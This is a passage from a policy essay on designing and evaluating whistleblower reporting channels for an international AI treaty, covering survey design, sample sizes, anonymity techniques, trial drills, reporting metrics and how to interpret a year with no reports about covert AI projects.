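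This worry is realistic, since some European governments restricted direct reporting even though the directive allowed it. The evaluations do not record any of them citing culture, and a treaty party would probably cite secrecy first. The directive does not affect national laws on classified information, and if an AI treaty copied that clause, a state could close the channel by classifying the project. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has a better provision, which obliges the treaty body to protect the state secrets it receives. A state could then demand careful handling of a report but could not block it.

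The national office's advantage is its speed against a company that is hiding chips. Whether that advantage applies depends on who is cheating, not on culture, and the insider can usually judge that better than the treaty's drafters.

A treaty can save trouble by setting one rule for all countries, as the example of anonymous reports shows. The directive let each country decide whether to accept them. Of the 28 NEIWA members that answered the survey, 20 had laws that explicitly allow anonymous reports and four, including those in Latvia and Croatia, had laws that forbid them. In April 2026, NEIWA (2026) asked the Commission to require all member states to accept anonymous reports.

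### Testing the channel with AI staff

Before launch, a designer can find out which local differences are worth having. The earlier surveys used a tax-evasion story, offered no foreign recipient and questioned students or office workers. A survey of AI staff could fix all three faults by giving each person a short story in which an engineer discovers a breach, with three details chosen at random:

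- **Receiver:** the national office, resident treaty staff, the treaty body's headquarters or a third state.
- **Identity rule:** named, confidential, or anonymous with two-way contact.
- **Breach:** a company hiding chips from its government, or a secret training run by the government itself.

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions. Respondents say how likely they would be to report in the engineer's place. Because versions are assigned at random, the group that reads about the national office should be about as fearful and collectivist as the group that reads about a third state, so a clear difference between their answers comes from the receiver.

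The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations (*d*). For two groups, the standard formula is

*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *d* = 0.3, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group. Detecting a gap as small as the one between Korean and British students on anonymous reporting, about 0.25, would take about 250 per group.

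Testing four receivers with 175 people each requires 700 people. The same sample also covers the other two details, with about 233 people for each identity rule and 350 for each type of breach.

Tailoring the channel to each country requires a larger sample, because the designer has to know whether the effect of the receiver differs between countries. That means comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error. With two countries and two receivers, the survey needs about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so even a good response rate would leave too few respondents.

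Asking everyone to rate both receivers requires fewer respondents. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 175 people per country are enough, or 350 in total. However, respondents can then see what the survey is comparing, and some will adjust their answers to look consistent or loyal.

AI staff are also hard to sample. FH Graubünden's *Whistleblowing Report 2019* (2019) drew random samples of 331 to 365 companies in each of four European countries, but there is no public register of AI staff to sample from. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up and about disclosure channels. To keep out impostors, it recruits through verified entry points, includes industry trivia that only insiders should know, and removes contradictory answers.

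The survey page promises "no metadata collection", but also says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This monitoring may cover only timing and navigation, but a nervous engineer might quit the survey on reading about it. Any survey for a treaty should explain exactly what it records.

AIWI's survey does not cover Chinese labs, but a treaty survey would have to. Melman warned in 1958 that answers mean little where people cannot safely criticise their government, and that still applies. Researchers could question Chinese AI staff abroad, for example at conferences, but people who can travel freely probably face less risk than those on a secret project. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to interview AI personnel in neutral locations, which might suit a survey too.

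### Asking without exposing the person who answers

The random stories partly protect respondents, who don't have to say whether they have seen a real breach. For direct questions, such as "Would you report your own government to a foreign body?", survey researchers have two established techniques.

One is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965. In a common version, the respondent secretly rolls a die. On a one she answers "yes", on a six she answers "no", and on any other number she tells the truth, so a "yes" does not prove that her true answer is "yes". If 30% of all answers are "yes", the researcher subtracts the forced sixth and divides by two-thirds, which gives an estimated true share of 20%.

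However, someone who sees a person's "yes" in this example can raise their estimate of the probability that she would really report from 20% to about 56%. The protection also requires a sample about three times as large as a direct question would need.

The other technique is the list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone says only how many statements apply to them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20% agreed with the sensitive statement. A respondent reveals her answer to the sensitive statement only if all five statements apply to her, or none do. But with 175 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so researchers could not distinguish a true 20% from zero.

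With a few hundred AI staff in two countries, neither technique would give a precise answer. A designer would probably learn more from the random stories and could reserve randomised response for one or two questions.

### Trial runs

Stated intentions overstate action, as Gallup's surveys showed, so the treaty body should also test what people do.

In a simple trial, the treaty body could ask staff at declared labs to send a harmless code word through the channel from home. If 400 people receive codes and 250 codes arrive, it can ask the other 150 whether they forgot, could not find the form or could not connect. Baker and colleagues worry that a state could block or alter insiders' messages. The trial would help detect this, since codes would go missing or arrive changed. Regular drills would also give real reporters cover, because many other people would be contacting the treaty body that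 week. The drills would not show whether people would dare to make a real report, because sending a code is safe.

Sting operations, another of Scher's proposals, could come closer. They would include fake recruitment to catch researchers who are willing to join a covert project. The treaty body would also know how many people had something to report, which is rare. If 50 researchers received a fake offer and five reported it, the reporting rate would be 10%. But stings could do serious harm. Once staff heard about them, some might mistake a real covert project for a test and ignore it, and others might trust the treaty body less. Drills seem worth running everywhere, but stings would need the agreement of both sides and would measure reporting in a less frightening situation than a real one.

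### What to measure after launch

Maslen lists metrics for internal systems, including staff awareness, the number of cases, their outcomes and the time they take. A treaty body can also measure where people give up. The figures below are invented and describe five channels that each serve 5,000 staff.

| | Works | Few know of it | Known but feared | Confusing form | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
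| Staff aware of the channel | 80% | 15% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| First contacts in a year | 30 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Full reports | 20 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Full reports that are anonymous | 11 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Anonymous reporters who answer questions | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The second and third channels look almost the same in the treaty body's records. Only a survey of staff can tell them apart, and they need different remedies, since publicity helps the second but could do little for the third. Staff at AI labs may not know about the channel. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, interviews with current and former insiders found that many do not know, understand or trust their own company's system.

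Reports per eligible insider is easy to misread when compared between countries, because organisations count reports differently. NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations that use the company's reporting systems. The median was 1.86 reports per 100 employees in North America and 0.77 in Europe. But within Europe, the median was 0.50 for organisations that counted only web and telephone reports and 0.95 for those that counted every source, including conversations with managers. Counting rules can therefore account for much of what looks like a difference in willingness to report, so the treaty body should define what counts as a report before it compares countries.

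NAVEX also leaves out organisations with fewer than 10 reports a year. At the European median reporting rate, that excludes a typical organisation with fewer than about 1,300 employees, along with larger ones whose staff report little or nothing. Its medians therefore describe channels that people use, and a treaty body worried about silence should not treat them as normal. The reporting rate is meaningful only for declared labs and suppliers, because the number of eligible insiders in a secret project is unknown.

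The share of reports made anonymously was over 80% at the Greek and Swedish authorities in NEIWA's survey and under 20% at the French, Dutch and Polish ones. Sweden and the Netherlands both count as individualist and egalitarian on Hofstede's scales, so those cultural traits are unlikely to explain the difference between them. It may instead reflect Dutch law, which accepts anonymous reports only through a lawyer or confidant, or the fact that the Swedish respondent was the work-safety agency, which handles different complaints. The share also varied within Belgium, where the federal and Brussels ombudsmen fell into different bands.

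NAVEX treats a low share of anonymous reports as a sign of trust, but it could also mean that people who need anonymity have stopped reporting. A fall in the share is a good sign only if the total number of reports holds steady or rises.

The weak point of anonymous reporting is that investigators can follow up only some of the reports. In the typical organisation in NAVEX's data, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system even once. Some had no reason to return because nobody had asked them anything. Still, most anonymous reporters may never gain the credibility that reporters in Young's experiment gained by replying.

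In NEIWA's survey, 11 of 23 authorities had a tool for talking to anonymous reporters. NEIWA says that such tools are associated with a much higher rate of investigation, but only nine authorities could supply that rate, so the link is plausible but poorly measured. Germany's authority pointed out that named reporters sometimes stop replying too.

The software can count how many people reach each page of the form, without recording who they are, to show where they drop out between first contact and full report. If half of them leave at the question about their employer, the treaty body can move that question to the end or make it optional. If drop-out jumps on every page at once, news of an arrest is a more likely cause than bad wording.

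The treaty body should also ask reporters later whether anyone has punished them, if it can do so safely. At least 57% of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study suffered retaliation.

Small numbers limit all of these measures. A channel that expects 30 contacts a year will get between about 19 and 41 by chance, so one bad year proves little. Publishing small numbers is also dangerous. If an annual report listed "one report, China", Beijing would learn that someone had talked. The treaty body could publish combined totals for all countries a year late and keep the national figures confidential.

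### How to read silence

Suppose that, before the channel opens, inspectors put the chance of a covert project in a country at 20%. A year passes without a report. If the project exists, let *s* be the chance that nobody reports it. If it does not exist, silence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a project exists is now

0.2 × *s* ÷ (0.2 × *s* + 0.8)

If the channel would catch 87% of projects in a year, *s* is 0.13 and the answer is about 3%. If it would catch 18%, *s* is 0.82 and the answer is about 17%, barely lower than before. Planted tips don't change these results as long as inspectors can recognise them or the tips are equally likely in both cases.

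| Chance of catching a project in a year | Chance of a project after one silent year | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 49%, with even odds that one lasting fear silences everyone | 11% | 11% |
| 18% | 17% | 12% |

Where one lasting fear keeps everyone quiet, the first silent year already contains nearly all the information that the channel will ever give.

Inspectors will not know which row they are in, but the drills and the other measures can narrow it down. Questions and mistaken reports help, since they suggest that people can reach the channel and are willing to use it. About 8% of the reports in NAVEX's data are inquiries rather than allegations. If a country regularly sends a few questions and test codes but no allegations, the lack of allegations is some evidence that there is nothing to report. If the questions and codes stop as well, the likeliest explanation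 is that the state has blocked the channel or frightened people away from it, and inspectors should go back to their original 20% or higher.

Even when a channel works, its silence is weak evidence against small projects. Baker and colleagues list insiders' lack of information as a separate obstacle, and a state can divide the work so that few people understand it. Suppose the original 20% chance splits equally between a large project that 200 people know about and a tiny one that 12 know about, and each person has a 1% chance of reporting during the year. After a silent year, the chance of the large project falls from 10% to about 1.5%, while the chance of the tiny one stays at about 9.8%. Inspectors who trust the channel should then spend less effort looking for large sites and more on chip sales, smuggling and the few suppliers who might have served a small project.
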